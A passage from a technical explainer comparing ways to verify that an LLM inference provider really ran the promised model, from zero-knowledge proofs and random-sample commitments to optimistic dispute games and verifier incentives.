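Faster proving has come with larger proofs. zkLLM's elliptic-curve commitments are slow to compute but fit in under 200 kilobytes, while Sable's hash-based proof is about 700 times as large. A provider that made a million proofs of that size a day would produce 141 terabytes. Solberg plans to reduce the size through recursion, in which the provider makes a second, smaller proof that a verifier would accept the first one. Solberg has built only part of the first recursive layer and estimates that it would add about 10% to the proving work.

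### What integer models lose in accuracy

Besides using GPU time, Sable lowers the quality of the answers, because it proves inference on an integer version of each model. Perplexity is a common measure of this loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. On WikiText-2, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-32B rises from 5.15 in the 16-bit version to 5.58 in the integer version, an increase of 8.3%. An ordinary 8-bit floating-point version raises it by only 0.7%.

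Solberg also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Version | Increase in perplexity | Same first choice as 16-bit | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit | | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Sable's integers | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
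| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit | | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | 8-bit floating point | 0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Sable's integers | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit | | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | 8-bit floating point | 0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | Sable's integers | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The test scores fall much less than one might expect from the agreement figures. Where the integer and 16-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B prefer different tokens, often neither matches the text, or both are reasonable. The share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly falls from 62.0% to 60.4%.

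Still, customers may notice differences that the scores don't show. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers by reasoning aloud ("Okay, let's see..."), compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. Its answers were correct less often when they began this way, and Solberg attributes most of its lower score to this change in style.

Greater precision would make the proofs slower. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest known source of error is the rounding of queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to weight earlier tokens. Storing them in 12 bits instead of 8 would remove 37% of the perplexity gap. Solberg estimates that the proof would also take 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384, because the scores would no longer fit in the exponential table without another rounding step.

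Solberg reports that the first choice of FlashProve's integer model differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another. This is a closer match than any of Sable's models, although Anthropic's team ran no task benchmarks. At those rates, an honest provider serving the 16-bit model would fail FlashProve's default test on 34 to 47 tokens of a 500-token answer. The looser test for complete replies is presumably meant to tolerate such differences.

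Wang reports no significant loss of accuracy, as do Gailly and colleagues. Both worked with small models, so their results do not show whether a model with tens of billions of parameters could keep its accuracy at Sable's speed.

### The cost of serving a provable model

An honest provider has to run the integer model for every request it might later have to prove exactly. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's engine generated 213 tokens per second, including the time to process the prompts (prefill), while SGLang in 8 bits generated 366. Every answer took about 72% more GPU time, even if the provider never proved it. Better software could reduce this overhead, mainly by speeding up prefill.

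The extra GPU time for serving the integer model matters most when customers ask for proofs of only a few responses. If they pick one response in 1,000 at random, after receiving it, proofs with an overhead of 69 would add about 7% to the total GPU time, compared with 72% for serving the integer model. But as with random reruns, a single altered answer would probably go unchecked.

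## What is gained by committing to a computation and opening random parts of it?

A commitment stops the provider from changing its record, but a provider that ran a model that needs less compute, or invented its intermediate values, could still open any part of that record correctly. The verifier has to recompute some parts of the record to check whether it is correct, and the provider must not know which parts until it has published the commitment.

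Recomputing a few random parts of the committed record takes far less work than proving or rerunning the whole computation. The protection this gives depends on how widely a false answer spreads errors through the record.

### Following a path from the answer to the prompt

The simplest test is to pick one intermediate value at random and recompute it from the values that feed into it. Anchuri and colleagues found that this misses too much, because different models often compute nearly the same values in their early layers and diverge only later. Their protocol therefore follows a path through every layer:

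1. Before the service starts, a trusted party publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The provider runs the model, saves all the intermediate values, and sends the verifier the output and the Merkle root of those values.
3. The verifier replies with a random number, which determines the path. The path starts at a random value in the output layer.
4. The provider opens that value, all the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
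5. The verifier checks the openings against the two commitments, recomputes the value and compares it with the one in the record.
6. The path moves to one of the values that fed into it, chosen at random, and both sides repeat steps 4 and 5 until they reach the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

Suppose a tiny network has the inputs 1 and 2, two middle values and one output. The first middle value is the sum of the inputs, 1 + 2 = 3. The second is three times the first input minus the second input, 3 · 1 − 2 = 1. The output is twice the first middle value plus the second, 2 · 3 + 1 = 7. A provider that wants to return 9 can record the first middle value as 4, and the output will pass its check because 2 · 4 + 1 = 9. If the path then moves to the first middle value, the verifier computes 1 + 2 = 3, finds 4 in the record and rejects. If the path moves to the second, everything the verifier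 checks matches and it accepts.

The provider in this example escapes detection half the time because the layer has two values. In a layer with N values, one path has a 1/N chance of finding a single false value. Llama-2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so a verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding one false number. At 3.4 MB per path, sending each path separately would take 42 GB, three times the size of the model's weights at two bytes per weight.

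The output layer of a language model is even wider, since it has a score for every token in the vocabulary. A provider could run the right model and then raise one score so that a token of its choice wins. This would change the answer, though it would save no computation. With Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary, a random path would have a 1 in 152,064 chance of starting at the altered score.

### Trace separation

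Anchuri and colleagues therefore limit their formal claim to a provider that runs a different model and commits to the values that model really produced. They call the full list of intermediate values a trace, and their claim rests on a condition called trace separation. If the two models' outputs differ by at least some amount, their traces must also differ by at least some amount, except with a small probability ε₁. The random path must also be a good test, meaning that it accepts a trace that far from the true one with a probability of at most ε₂. The soundness error is then at most

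ε₁ + ε₂

Nobody has proved that neural networks satisfy the first condition, so Anchuri and colleagues tested it. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They gave both copies 3,522 pictures of dogs. At each step of a path, they applied the first copy's weights to both copies' incoming values and measured the difference between the results. On each of the 176,100 paths, the average difference was at least 0.070.

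The language model test compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base model it was trained from, whose weights differ by only about 5%. On 25 pieces of text, the average difference between the two models grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

These results support trace separation but are weaker evidence for the path test, because the experiments measured distance from the true model's values, which the verifier doesn't have. The verifier can only check whether each recorded value follows from the ones before it. In the small example, the forged output is 2 away from the true one, but half of the paths still pass the test.

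The attack experiments have the same problem. In one attack on Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues searched for false inputs that would reproduce a given output, adjusting them step by step to reduce the error. In about 3.5 million path evaluations, the forged values were never closer than 0.373 to the true ones. In another attack, they swapped the scores of the most and least probable tokens and adjusted the early values to fit. The closest result was 0.031. These methods failed to reproduce the true trace, but a forger may not need to, because a forged trace only has to be consistent along most paths.

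Security also depends on how much numerical error the verifier tolerates. In a three-layer network, an attack that worked backwards from the output by inverting the weight matrices came within 0.1 of the true values at every layer in 73.3% of cases, but never within 0.0001. A verifier that has to allow for rounding differences between GPUs may not be able to set a limit that tight. Anchuri and colleagues leave quantized models for future work, although coarser rounding is one of the most likely ways to cheat. They also leave open whether the method is secure against arbitrary forgeries by a language model provider.

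On one RTX 3090 GPU, committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model, about 67,000 times as long. The commitment is fast because the provider hashes whole rows of 4,096 numbers, and the trace has only 12,288 rows. Verification takes 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds. But the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and half of it is weights and their openings.

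Those openings reveal the weights, so the protocol does not suit a secret model. The verifier must also send its random number live, because with Fiat–Shamir the provider could retry until the path missed the false value.

### TensorCommitments: checking the most sensitive layers

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the checks on layers where tampering changes the answer most. The provider commits to the hidden state after each block of layers, and the verifier chooses which layers to audit after receiving the commitment. The verifier then samples entries, checks each entry's inputs against the commitment, and recomputes the entry from those inputs and the public weights, allowing a small tolerance.

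The commitment uses polynomials instead of hashes. For example, if f(x) = 2x + 1, then f(2) = 5. Subtracting 5 from f(x) gives 2x − 4, which x − 2 divides exactly. Any other claimed value for f(2) would leave a remainder. To open a value, the provider commits to the quotient, and the verifier checks the division at one secret point hidden in the public parameters. Whoever creates the parameters has to destroy the secret, because anyone who knew it could open the commitment to false values.

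Fitting a polynomial to a long list of values is slow, so Baser and colleagues arrange the values in a grid and use a polynomial with several variables. For 4,096 values, going from one variable to two cut the fitting time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

The probability that the verifier accepts a false record is at most

1 − p · [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

plus a negligible term for breaking the cryptography. Here p is the probability that the verifier audits a particular altered layer, ρ is the share of that layer's entries that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and k is the number of entries sampled. If p is 0.5, ρ is 10% and k is 20, the false record passes up to 56% of the time. Even with unlimited samples, it could pass half the time, because half the time the verifier never looks at that layer.

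The choice of layers to audit therefore matters. Baser and colleagues rank layers by a statistic of their weights that predicts how strongly noise in a layer affects the output. They then simulated a provider that knew the verifier's policy. When the verifier always audited the top-ranked layers, every attack escaped, but only 4% changed the output. When it chose layers at random, about 20% of attacks escaped, and 10.6% of all attacks both escaped and changed the output. A customer who mainly wants the right answer might prefer the fixed choice, but one who wants the computation they paid for needs some randomness, because otherwise a provider could save money indefinitely on layers that nobody audits.

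For Llama 2-13B on an A100, the provider's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds after a 10.2-second inference, an overhead of 0.97%. Verification took 12 milliseconds and needed no GPU. The percentage would be higher on a busy server, where batching reduces the inference time per request. On three newer models of 9 to 14 billion parameters, the overhead was between 0.39% and 0.93%.

The method detected 96.0% of the attacks on Llama 2-13B, compared with 82.6% for TOPLOC. For 4-bit weights, the rates were 90% and 62%. The overall rates somewhat overstate the new method's advantage, because Baser and colleagues designed many of the attacks to leave the final hidden state almost unchanged, and TOPLOC checks only that state.

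### IMMACULATE: committing to the scores

In IMMACULATE, the provider commits only to the scores it used to choose each token, or just to the positions of the 20 highest scores. Guo and colleagues put the storage at about 1 kilobyte per token for the largest open models. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, sends requests, and reveals itself after receiving the answers. The provider must then run the full-precision model over the same tokens and prove, without disclosing the weights, how far its committed scores are from the full-precision ones.

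One measure of this gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the provider's probabilities are 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21 and the full-precision ones are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.04. For Llama 3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens when the provider ran the model honestly in 16 bits. The share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit numbers and to 11% when the provider substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. The auditor flags a response if the distance exceeds such a limit at too many tokens.

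Across four models and three sets of questions, this rule caught 1.3% to 10.3% of 8-bit responses and 42% to 99% of responses from a smaller model. It flagged none of the thousands of honest responses, and Guo and colleagues estimate from the shape of the distribution that it would flag fewer than one in 100,000.

To make up for weak detection, Guo and colleagues propose 3,000 audits a day and would reject the provider after more than three flags. In their example, the provider cheats on a tenth of requests and 1% of the cheating is recognized. The provider then has about a 35% chance of being rejected each day, and about a two-in-a-million chance of escaping rejection for 30 days.

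Saving and committing to the scores reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. An audited request takes 400 to 900 times as long as the inference. That figure is for a prototype that reruns the model in a protected area of an Intel processor, so the auditor has to trust Intel's hardware. Guo and colleagues say a zero-knowledge proof could replace the rerun, with substantially more overhead.

### FlashProve-Next: proving random blocks

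Song's FlashProve-Next combines random sampling with a proof of inference. The provider runs its usual floating-point model and records the values that pass between blocks of the computation. After finishing the answer, it commits to the record with a Merkle tree, and a hash of the commitment selects a sample of blocks. The provider then proves in zero knowledge that each sampled block's output follows from its recorded input. It opens the Merkle tree inside the proof, so the verifier doesn't see the values or which layers they came from.

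The proof has to allow for rounding, and a fixed tolerance would not work. The bf16 format rounds numbers to within about 0.4%, so adding 1,000 and −999 after rounding each can give an error of almost 8, although the true answer is 1. Song therefore calculates the permitted error for each block from the size of the numbers that go into it. Each check starts from the values the provider's program recorded, so errors from earlier blocks do not add up.

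Blocks enter the sample in proportion to their cost. A block that takes twice as much computation is twice as likely to come up, and the provider cannot change these costs after committing to the model. Suppose a share s of the work, measured by cost, is bad. One sample then falls on good work with probability 1 − s, and k independent samples all fall on good work with probability

(1 − s)ᵏ

If half the work is bad, each sample halves the provider's chance of passing, and 105 samples reduce it to 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The chance has to be this small because the samples come from a hash, so the provider can retry. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. The chance that at least one of them passes is then at most 2⁻⁴¹, which is within the target of 2⁻⁴⁰.

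The default total is 315 because the provider draws 105 samples from each of three pools: the work on the prompt, the work on the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, a provider could skimp on the computation for generated tokens and use a long prompt to hide it. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the answer 500, generation accounts for only about 5% of the computation.

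The formal guarantee tolerates bad work just under half of the cost because Song chose the number of samples for a share of one half. The samples themselves are stricter. With 49% bad work, the provider would need about 2¹⁰² attempts to find a sample that missed all of it. The protection weakens steadily as the bad share falls:

| Bad share of a pool | Average attempts to pass 105 samples | Samples per pool for the full guarantee | Proving work relative to the default |
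|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 × 10³¹ | 105 | 1 |
| 30% | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 205 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 327 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 64,000 | 691 | 6.6 |

A provider with 10% bad work in one pool would almost always pass the check, because making 64,000 attempts requires little more than extra hashing. If an outside source supplies the random seed after the provider has committed, the provider can retry fewer times. For that case, Song uses 51 samples per pool, 153 in all, and accepts an error of 2⁻²⁰.

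According to Song, the guarantee also doesn't cover small changes a provider makes to the output after doing the full computation, computational shortcuts whose effects are no larger than rounding, or some cheats designed around the proof system's own checks.

Sampling has not yet made these proofs fast. FlashProve-Next took 450 seconds on a GPU to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B with 153 samples. Sable needs 92.5 seconds to prove every step for 4,096 tokens on a model about 50 times as large, although the GPUs and workloads differ. FlashProve-Next may compare better on longer responses because its proving work depends mainly on the number of samples.

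For now, the main advantage of committing to a computation and opening random parts of it is that the provider can keep its floating-point model. The provider must still adopt a particular rule for choosing tokens, which slowed decoding by 3.8% to 7.2% in tests on Qwen3-0.6B. By comparison, serving Sable's integer model took about 72% more GPU time per answer than ordinary 8-bit serving.

### Compared with a full proof or a full rerun

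| Method | Extra work | What the verifier relies on | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random paths | 5.8 ms to commit, Llama-2-7B | Trace separation | A substitute model with clearly different outputs |
| TensorCommitments | 0.97% of inference, Llama 2-13B | Public weights, an honest setup | Widespread errors in the audited layers |
| IMMACULATE | Up to 1% of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times inference per audit | Intel's hardware, in the prototype | Frequent substitution or coarser rounding |
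| FlashProve-Next | 450 s per proof, Qwen3-0.6B | Cryptography, stated rounding limits | Bad work or token choices making up at least half of a pool |
| Full rerun | 31% to 57% of inference at 32 requests, paid by the verifier | Its own copy of the weights, a tested threshold | Most changes larger than rounding |
| Full proof (Sable) | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B | Cryptography, an integer model | Any wrong step |

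The methods differ most when a provider changes very little. Suppose it changes one token in a 500-token answer, turning "safe" into "unsafe". Sable's proof covers every token, so the provider could not produce a valid proof for the changed answer. A verifier that reran the model with a shared seed would find the mismatch if it checked individual tokens instead of an average. FlashProve-Next's 105 samples of token choices would include the changed token only about 19% of the time, and if they did, the provider could draw again. IMMACULATE measures the share of unusual tokens, so a single one might not be enough to flag the response.

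Routing a whole request to a smaller model is much easier to catch because it causes errors in most of the computation, so a few random checks can be enough. Committing takes little enough work that the provider can do it for every response, and the verifier can decide afterwards which responses to open.

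## When is one honest verifier enough?

A rerun convinces only the party that does it. A customer without a GPU has to rely on other people's reruns, and if a verifier says the provider's answer is false and the provider denies it, the customer can't tell which of them is lying. The customer could ask many verifiers and follow the majority. Several systems, according to their designers, need only one honest verifier, however many others lie or stay silent, because they give that verifier a way to prove it is right.

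### The assumption

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) assumes that, for each claimed result, either the provider is honest or at least one verifier is honest and will object before a deadline. The paper calls this AnyTrust, a term from the blockchain system Arbitrum. If 99 of 100 verifiers agree to stay silent about a false answer, the remaining one can still get it rejected.

Under the one-honest-verifier assumption, the customer doesn't have to know which verifier is honest, and it can be a different one for every job. The customer doesn't have to take any verifier's word either, because a verifier can only start a dispute, and an arbiter then decides who is right. Trusting one named verifier is riskier, because a customer who always believes a particular auditing firm will accept a false answer if the provider bribes that firm.

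The arbiter has to protect honest providers too. As Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali point out in *Game of Coding* (2026), an arbiter that hasn't done the computation can't tell whether the provider cheated or the accusation is false. If every objection succeeded, one dishonest verifier could block every correct answer.

### Refereed delegation

The idea goes back to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), who called it refereed delegation of computation in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*. A client with a weak computer gives the same job to two or more servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. If all the answers agree, the client can accept them, because one came from an honest server. If they differ, the client acts as a referee and questions the servers until it knows which one is wrong.

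One of their protocols needs only a single round of questions and is secure even against servers with unlimited computing power, but it covers a restricted class of computations. The later journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also describes a protocol for any efficiently computable function. It takes more rounds, but the number grows only logarithmically with the computation's length, and the only cryptography it needs is a secure hash function. A prototype called Quin applied it to ordinary Windows programs on cloud servers. Most designers of dispute systems for neural networks have followed this second protocol, including Anchuri and colleagues in a two-server variant of their method.

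In opML, a system by Conway and colleagues, only the provider has to run each job, whereas refereed delegation has every server run it. The provider's answer stands unless a verifier objects. Such systems are called optimistic.

### The dispute game

The arbiter in opML is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain together). Smart contracts can do very little computation. Conway and colleagues note that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices would exceed the limit for a whole block of transactions on Ethereum, the blockchain they use. The two sides therefore have to narrow their disagreement to a very small computation before the contract can settle it.

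In the game, the computation is a list of states S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ, where Sᵢ is the entire memory of a simple simulated computer after i instructions.

1. Both sides agree on S₀, which the model and the prompt determine, but disagree on Sₙ.
2. The verifier sends a Merkle root of its state at the midpoint.
3. The provider accepts or rejects that state. If it accepts, the dispute moves to the second half of the computation. If it rejects, the dispute moves to the first half.
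4. The two sides keep halving the remaining part until they agree on the state before a single instruction and disagree on the state after it.
5. The smart contract executes that instruction and compares the result with what each side claimed.

Suppose the computation starts at 0 and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to 8. The correct totals are 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28 and 36. The provider adds 7 instead of 6 at the sixth step and returns 37. The verifier sends the total after four steps, 10, and the provider accepts it. The verifier then sends the total after six steps, 21, which the provider rejects because it has 22. Finally, the verifier sends the total after five steps, 15, and the provider accepts it. Only the sixth step remains in dispute, so the contract adds 6 to 15, gets 21 and rules against the provider.

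The provider can't win by lying during the game. If it had rejected the correct total of 10, the dispute would have moved to the first four steps, where the provider would have had to defend another false total. An honest verifier's states are correct at both ends of the steps still in dispute, so checking the last step always confirms its claim. An honest provider wins against a false accuser for the same reason. A party that stops responding loses when its time runs out.

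Each round halves the range of disputed steps, so a computation of n steps takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. A computation of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps takes 20 rounds, and one twice as long takes 21. A pass of Qwen2.5-32B over 4,608 tokens involves about 150 trillion multiplications by weights. If each counted as one step, the game would take 48 rounds.

The contract never needs the whole memory, because each 32-byte block the instruction reads comes with 27 hashes (864 bytes), one for each level of the Merkle tree above the blocks.

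A simulated computer of this kind is too small and slow for a language model. The one in opML can't use a GPU and can address only 4 GB of memory, while the version of Llama that Conway and colleagues used takes about 26 GB. opML therefore splits the game into two phases. The parties first search among the model's large operations, such as matrix multiplications, which they can run on GPUs. They then translate only the disputed operation into simple instructions and search those. With 1,024 operations of 1,024 instructions each, each search takes 10 rounds. The total of 20 is the same as for a single search over all the instructions, but the parties have to commit to about 2,000 states instead of a million. A small zero-knowledge proof lets the contract check that the second search starts from the state where the first one ended.

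### Verde

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) returns to refereed delegation, in which several providers run the same job and an arbiter, who can be the client, resolves any disagreement. Verde was designed mainly for training but also works for inference. The arbiter finds the first step where the providers' hashes differ, which for text generation could be the step that produced one token, and then the first operator within that step on which they disagree.

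For every operator, each provider records what kind of operation it is, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The arbiter compares the two lists and asks both providers to open the first entry that differs. There are three possibilities:

- If the operation or its connections differ, the arbiter looks up the correct structure in the client's description of the model.
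- If the hash of an input differs, that input is either a weight or the output of an earlier operator. For a weight, only an honest provider can supply a Merkle proof that it belongs to the agreed model. For an earlier output, the arbiter checks the hash that both providers already gave for that operator.
- If only the outputs differ, the arbiter gets the agreed inputs and runs the operator itself.

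Only the last case requires any real computation, and according to Arun and colleagues it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Comparing hashes works only if the computations produce identical bits, even on different GPUs, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that adds numbers in a fixed order. It computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds up the products for each entry one after another, which leaves part of the GPU's parallel capacity unused. On an A100, RepOps made inference take 58% longer with a Llama model of about a billion parameters and 98% longer with the 8-billion-parameter version. On a T4, an older and smaller GPU, the smaller model took 218% longer.

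Two providers running the larger model would use about four times as much GPU time as a single ordinary run. That is far below the 69-fold overhead of Sable's proof on a busy server, although the baselines differ. RepOps was compared with ordinary 32-bit inference, the only format it supported. Most services use 8 or 16 bits, so the overhead relative to them would be higher.

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since packaged RepOps in a tool that gives users a receipt with each output so that another party can reproduce the run (*Introducing REE*). In April 2026, Gensyn reported cutting the tool's overhead for reproducible runs by a factor of three and added support for models of up to 72 billion parameters, which the tool splits into parts. The reduction is relative to an earlier version of the tool, so it doesn't give a new figure to compare with the 98%.

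If every provider is dishonest, Verde accepts a false answer. When their answers differ, the arbiter exposes all but one provider and accepts the remaining answer. When their answers match, no dispute begins. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, which could happen if they rent machines in the same data center.

### The conditions behind "enough"

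An honest verifier can protect a customer only under five conditions:

1. It has the weights, the full prompt and everything else it needs to rerun the job.
2. It checks this particular job.
3. It can finish its check and object before the deadline.
4. Its messages reach the arbiter.
5. The arbiter can recognize the correct result.

An honest verifier can't dispute a result without the data. If a provider publishes the hash of a prompt but withholds the prompt, the verifier may suspect fraud but can't compute the midpoint state that the dispute game requires. Conway and colleagues assume that the data is available. Alves and colleagues have the provider post an encrypted copy of each request and answer to a separate storage network, which must keep it until the deadline passes.

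A verifier that is honest but busy elsewhere doesn't help either. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten verifiers has an independent 50% chance of being malicious, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is not:

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999

If each of ten verifiers has an independent 50% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is 99.9%, while the chance that a strict majority are honest is only 38%. The chance that an honest verifier checks a given job is also 99.9% if every honest verifier checks every job. If each checks only a random tenth of the jobs, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. These figures also require the verifiers to be independent. Ten verifiers that belong to one company, or that all run the same faulty program, offer little more protection than one.

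The deadline must leave time for a full rerun, and the honest verifier must then stay online for every round of the game. Dishonest verifiers can also waste time by starting disputes they know they will lose. With m verifiers, Conway and colleagues put the longest possible delay at

Tₑ + (m − 1) · T_d

where Tₑ is the time to run the job and T_d the time for one dispute. With ten verifiers, a ten-minute job and one-hour disputes, a correct answer could take nine hours and ten minutes to become final. With a thousand verifiers it could take almost six weeks, although each false accuser would lose a deposit.

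A cheating provider can also win by keeping a verifier's objection from arriving before the deadline. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues explain that optimistic systems often set deadlines of several days because the blockchain may be congested or the parties that run it may leave out a verifier's messages. If those parties can block an objection for two days, it will miss a one-day deadline but can still meet a seven-day one.

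This condition means that one honest verifier is enough only if most of the parties that run the blockchain are honest too. Conway and colleagues class Ethereum itself as a system that relies on an honest majority. A dishonest majority of the parties that run it could exclude the objection or overturn the contract's ruling. In Verde, a client that acts as its own arbiter avoids the honest-majority assumption.

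### When the arbiter is a vote

The last condition fails most easily when other verifiers decide the dispute. Alves and colleagues write that a single honest verifier is enough to detect fraud in EigenAI, because reruns there match bit for bit. When someone objects, however, the system draws a committee of verifiers, who rerun the request and vote on whether the provider's output matches theirs. The output stands if at least two thirds vote that it matches. Otherwise the provider loses its deposit, and the committee's majority answer replaces the provider's.

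On a committee of nine with equal votes, six members who collude can approve a false answer even if the other three correctly object. Only four are needed to punish an honest provider. If they falsely report a mismatch, the five honest votes fall short of the two thirds needed for approval, and the provider loses its deposit. Alves and colleagues therefore assume that honest parties hold at least two thirds of the verifiers' total deposits. Their verifiers also run on hardware that attests to the program it is running, which should make false votes harder if the chips are trustworthy.

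In opML, adding dishonest verifiers doesn't change the ruling, because the contract executes the disputed instruction itself. One honest verifier is enough only if the arbiter checks the final step without relying on the other verifiers' judgments.

### When the final step allows for rounding

The contract in opML can compare exact values because the model uses fixed-point numbers or slow software arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a search for the first mismatch could stop at a harmless rounding difference instead of the fraud.

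A tolerance allows for small differences between honest reruns, but it can leave the final decision unclear. Suppose the rule accepts any value within 0.010 of an honest rerun, and the provider's value is 2.512. One honest verifier gets 2.503, a difference of 0.009, and accepts. Another, on a different GPU, gets 2.501, a difference of 0.011, and objects. Both are honest and have followed the rule correctly, so the rule has to specify exactly which rerun counts, as well as how large the tolerance is.

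*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses one kind of tolerance to find the disputed operator and offers two ways to judge it. To set the tolerances for the search, Yao, Su and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recorded how far each operator's outputs differed between GPUs, and tripled the largest differences. In each round of a dispute, the provider divides the computation into parts, and the verifier picks the first part whose output differs by more than these tolerances. For BERT-large, a small language model, the search took about 11 rounds with two parts per round and about three rounds with 12 or more.

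One way to judge the final operator is to calculate how much rounding error it could produce. The provider has to prove that its output lies within this bound of a reference computation whose arithmetic the rules fix exactly. For a sum of n numbers xᵢ, the worst-case error is approximately

(n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. If a sum has 4,097 terms whose absolute values total 100, the bound is 0.024. Rounding errors rarely all point in the same direction, so Yao and colleagues also use a tighter bound, which replaces n − 1 with about 4√(n − 1) and gives 0.0015. It holds with a probability of at least 99.93% if the errors are independent, so an honest provider could in principle exceed it.

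Checking whether a result falls within theoretical error bounds gives a definite ruling without requiring an honest majority, but the bounds are loose. In the language models Yao and colleagues tested, actual differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. They then searched for small changes to the intermediate values that would stay within the bounds but make the model choose a different token. On Qwen3-8B, up to 12.6% of these attacks succeeded within the worst-case bound and up to 2.4% within the tighter one.

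The other way is for a committee to rerun the operator and vote on whether the output lies within the measured limits. None of the 1,250 attempted attacks on each model succeeded under those limits, even after Yao and colleagues loosened them by a further factor of three, and 1,000 honest runs raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that the limits stop the attacks they tried, though other attacks might do better. But the vote requires an honest majority of the committee. TAO's users must therefore choose between an arbiter that lets some false answers through and a stricter one that can fail if most of its members are dishonest. The committee at least has little to compute, since it reruns one operator instead of the whole model.

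Near-ties between tokens need a separate rule, because a permitted rounding difference can change which token is selected. Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-break in advance, such as one based on a hash of public data. Two honest runs could still give different results for whether the gap between the tokens' scores is small enough for the tie-break to apply.

### Waiting and paying when nobody objects

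Optimistic systems add very little overhead for the provider when there is no dispute. The settings that TAO requires made Qwen3-8B 0.3% slower. If there is a dispute, the verifier's search takes 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the model, in addition to the rerun that revealed the problem.

The 0.3% doesn't include any checking. A lack of objections from verifiers is evidence that an answer is correct only if an honest verifier has rerun the job, and on a busy server each rerun costs about 31% to 57% as much as the original inference. For some jobs, TAO relies on occasional checks instead. In an example from Yao and colleagues, verifiers check 5% of jobs, so a false answer has a 95% chance of becoming final. Penalties may still make cheating unprofitable at that rate.

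Using a blockchain as the arbiter adds fees. Conway and colleagues assume that one message to the blockchain costs $1, while 1,000 tokens of GPT-3.5 inference cost $0.001 to compute. At those prices, posting each 1,000-token answer separately would cost a thousand times as much as producing it. A provider could avoid most of these fees by committing to many answers in one Merkle tree and posting only its root.

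Customers of an optimistic system also have to wait for the deadline for objections, which on a blockchain may be several days away. Conway and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a system could still give a final answer sooner than a cryptographic proof, and cited a proof that took about 80 minutes for a model with a million parameters. That advantage has largely disappeared, since Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes under two minutes to produce and verify.

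The customer can read the answer at once, but it remains provisional until the deadline passes. This is acceptable for an insurance claim or a prediction market, where payment can wait. Alves and colleagues also recommend EigenAI for trading bots, which is harder to justify because a bot that trades within seconds has already spent the money by the time a verifier objects. The provider loses its deposit, but that doesn't reverse the trade.

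## Why would a verifier do the work?

A verifier that reruns an answer pays for the GPU time and, if providers are mostly honest, almost never finds anything wrong. The one-honest-verifier assumption requires someone to keep paying for these checks anyway. A volunteer or a customer with a lot at stake might do so, but systems such as opML and EigenAI rely mainly on verifiers who work for money, so the payments to verifiers have to make checking worthwhile.

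Suppose a check costs the verifier c, the provider cheats with probability q, and a verifier that finds cheating earns R. Checking pays only if

qR > c

If a rerun costs 0.04 cents and catching a cheat earns $1, checking is profitable only when the provider cheats on more than one response in 2,500. If the verifier keeps a GPU on standby and each check costs 6 cents, that threshold rises to 6% of responses. Below the break-even rate, a verifier that cares only about money stops checking and cheating becomes safe again, a problem called the verifier's dilemma.

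Conway and colleagues model it as a game between one provider and one verifier. If the verifier always checks, the provider never cheats, so the verifier saves money by stopping, and then the provider gains by cheating. The game settles only when both sides act at random, with the provider cheating at the rate

q = c / (R + L)

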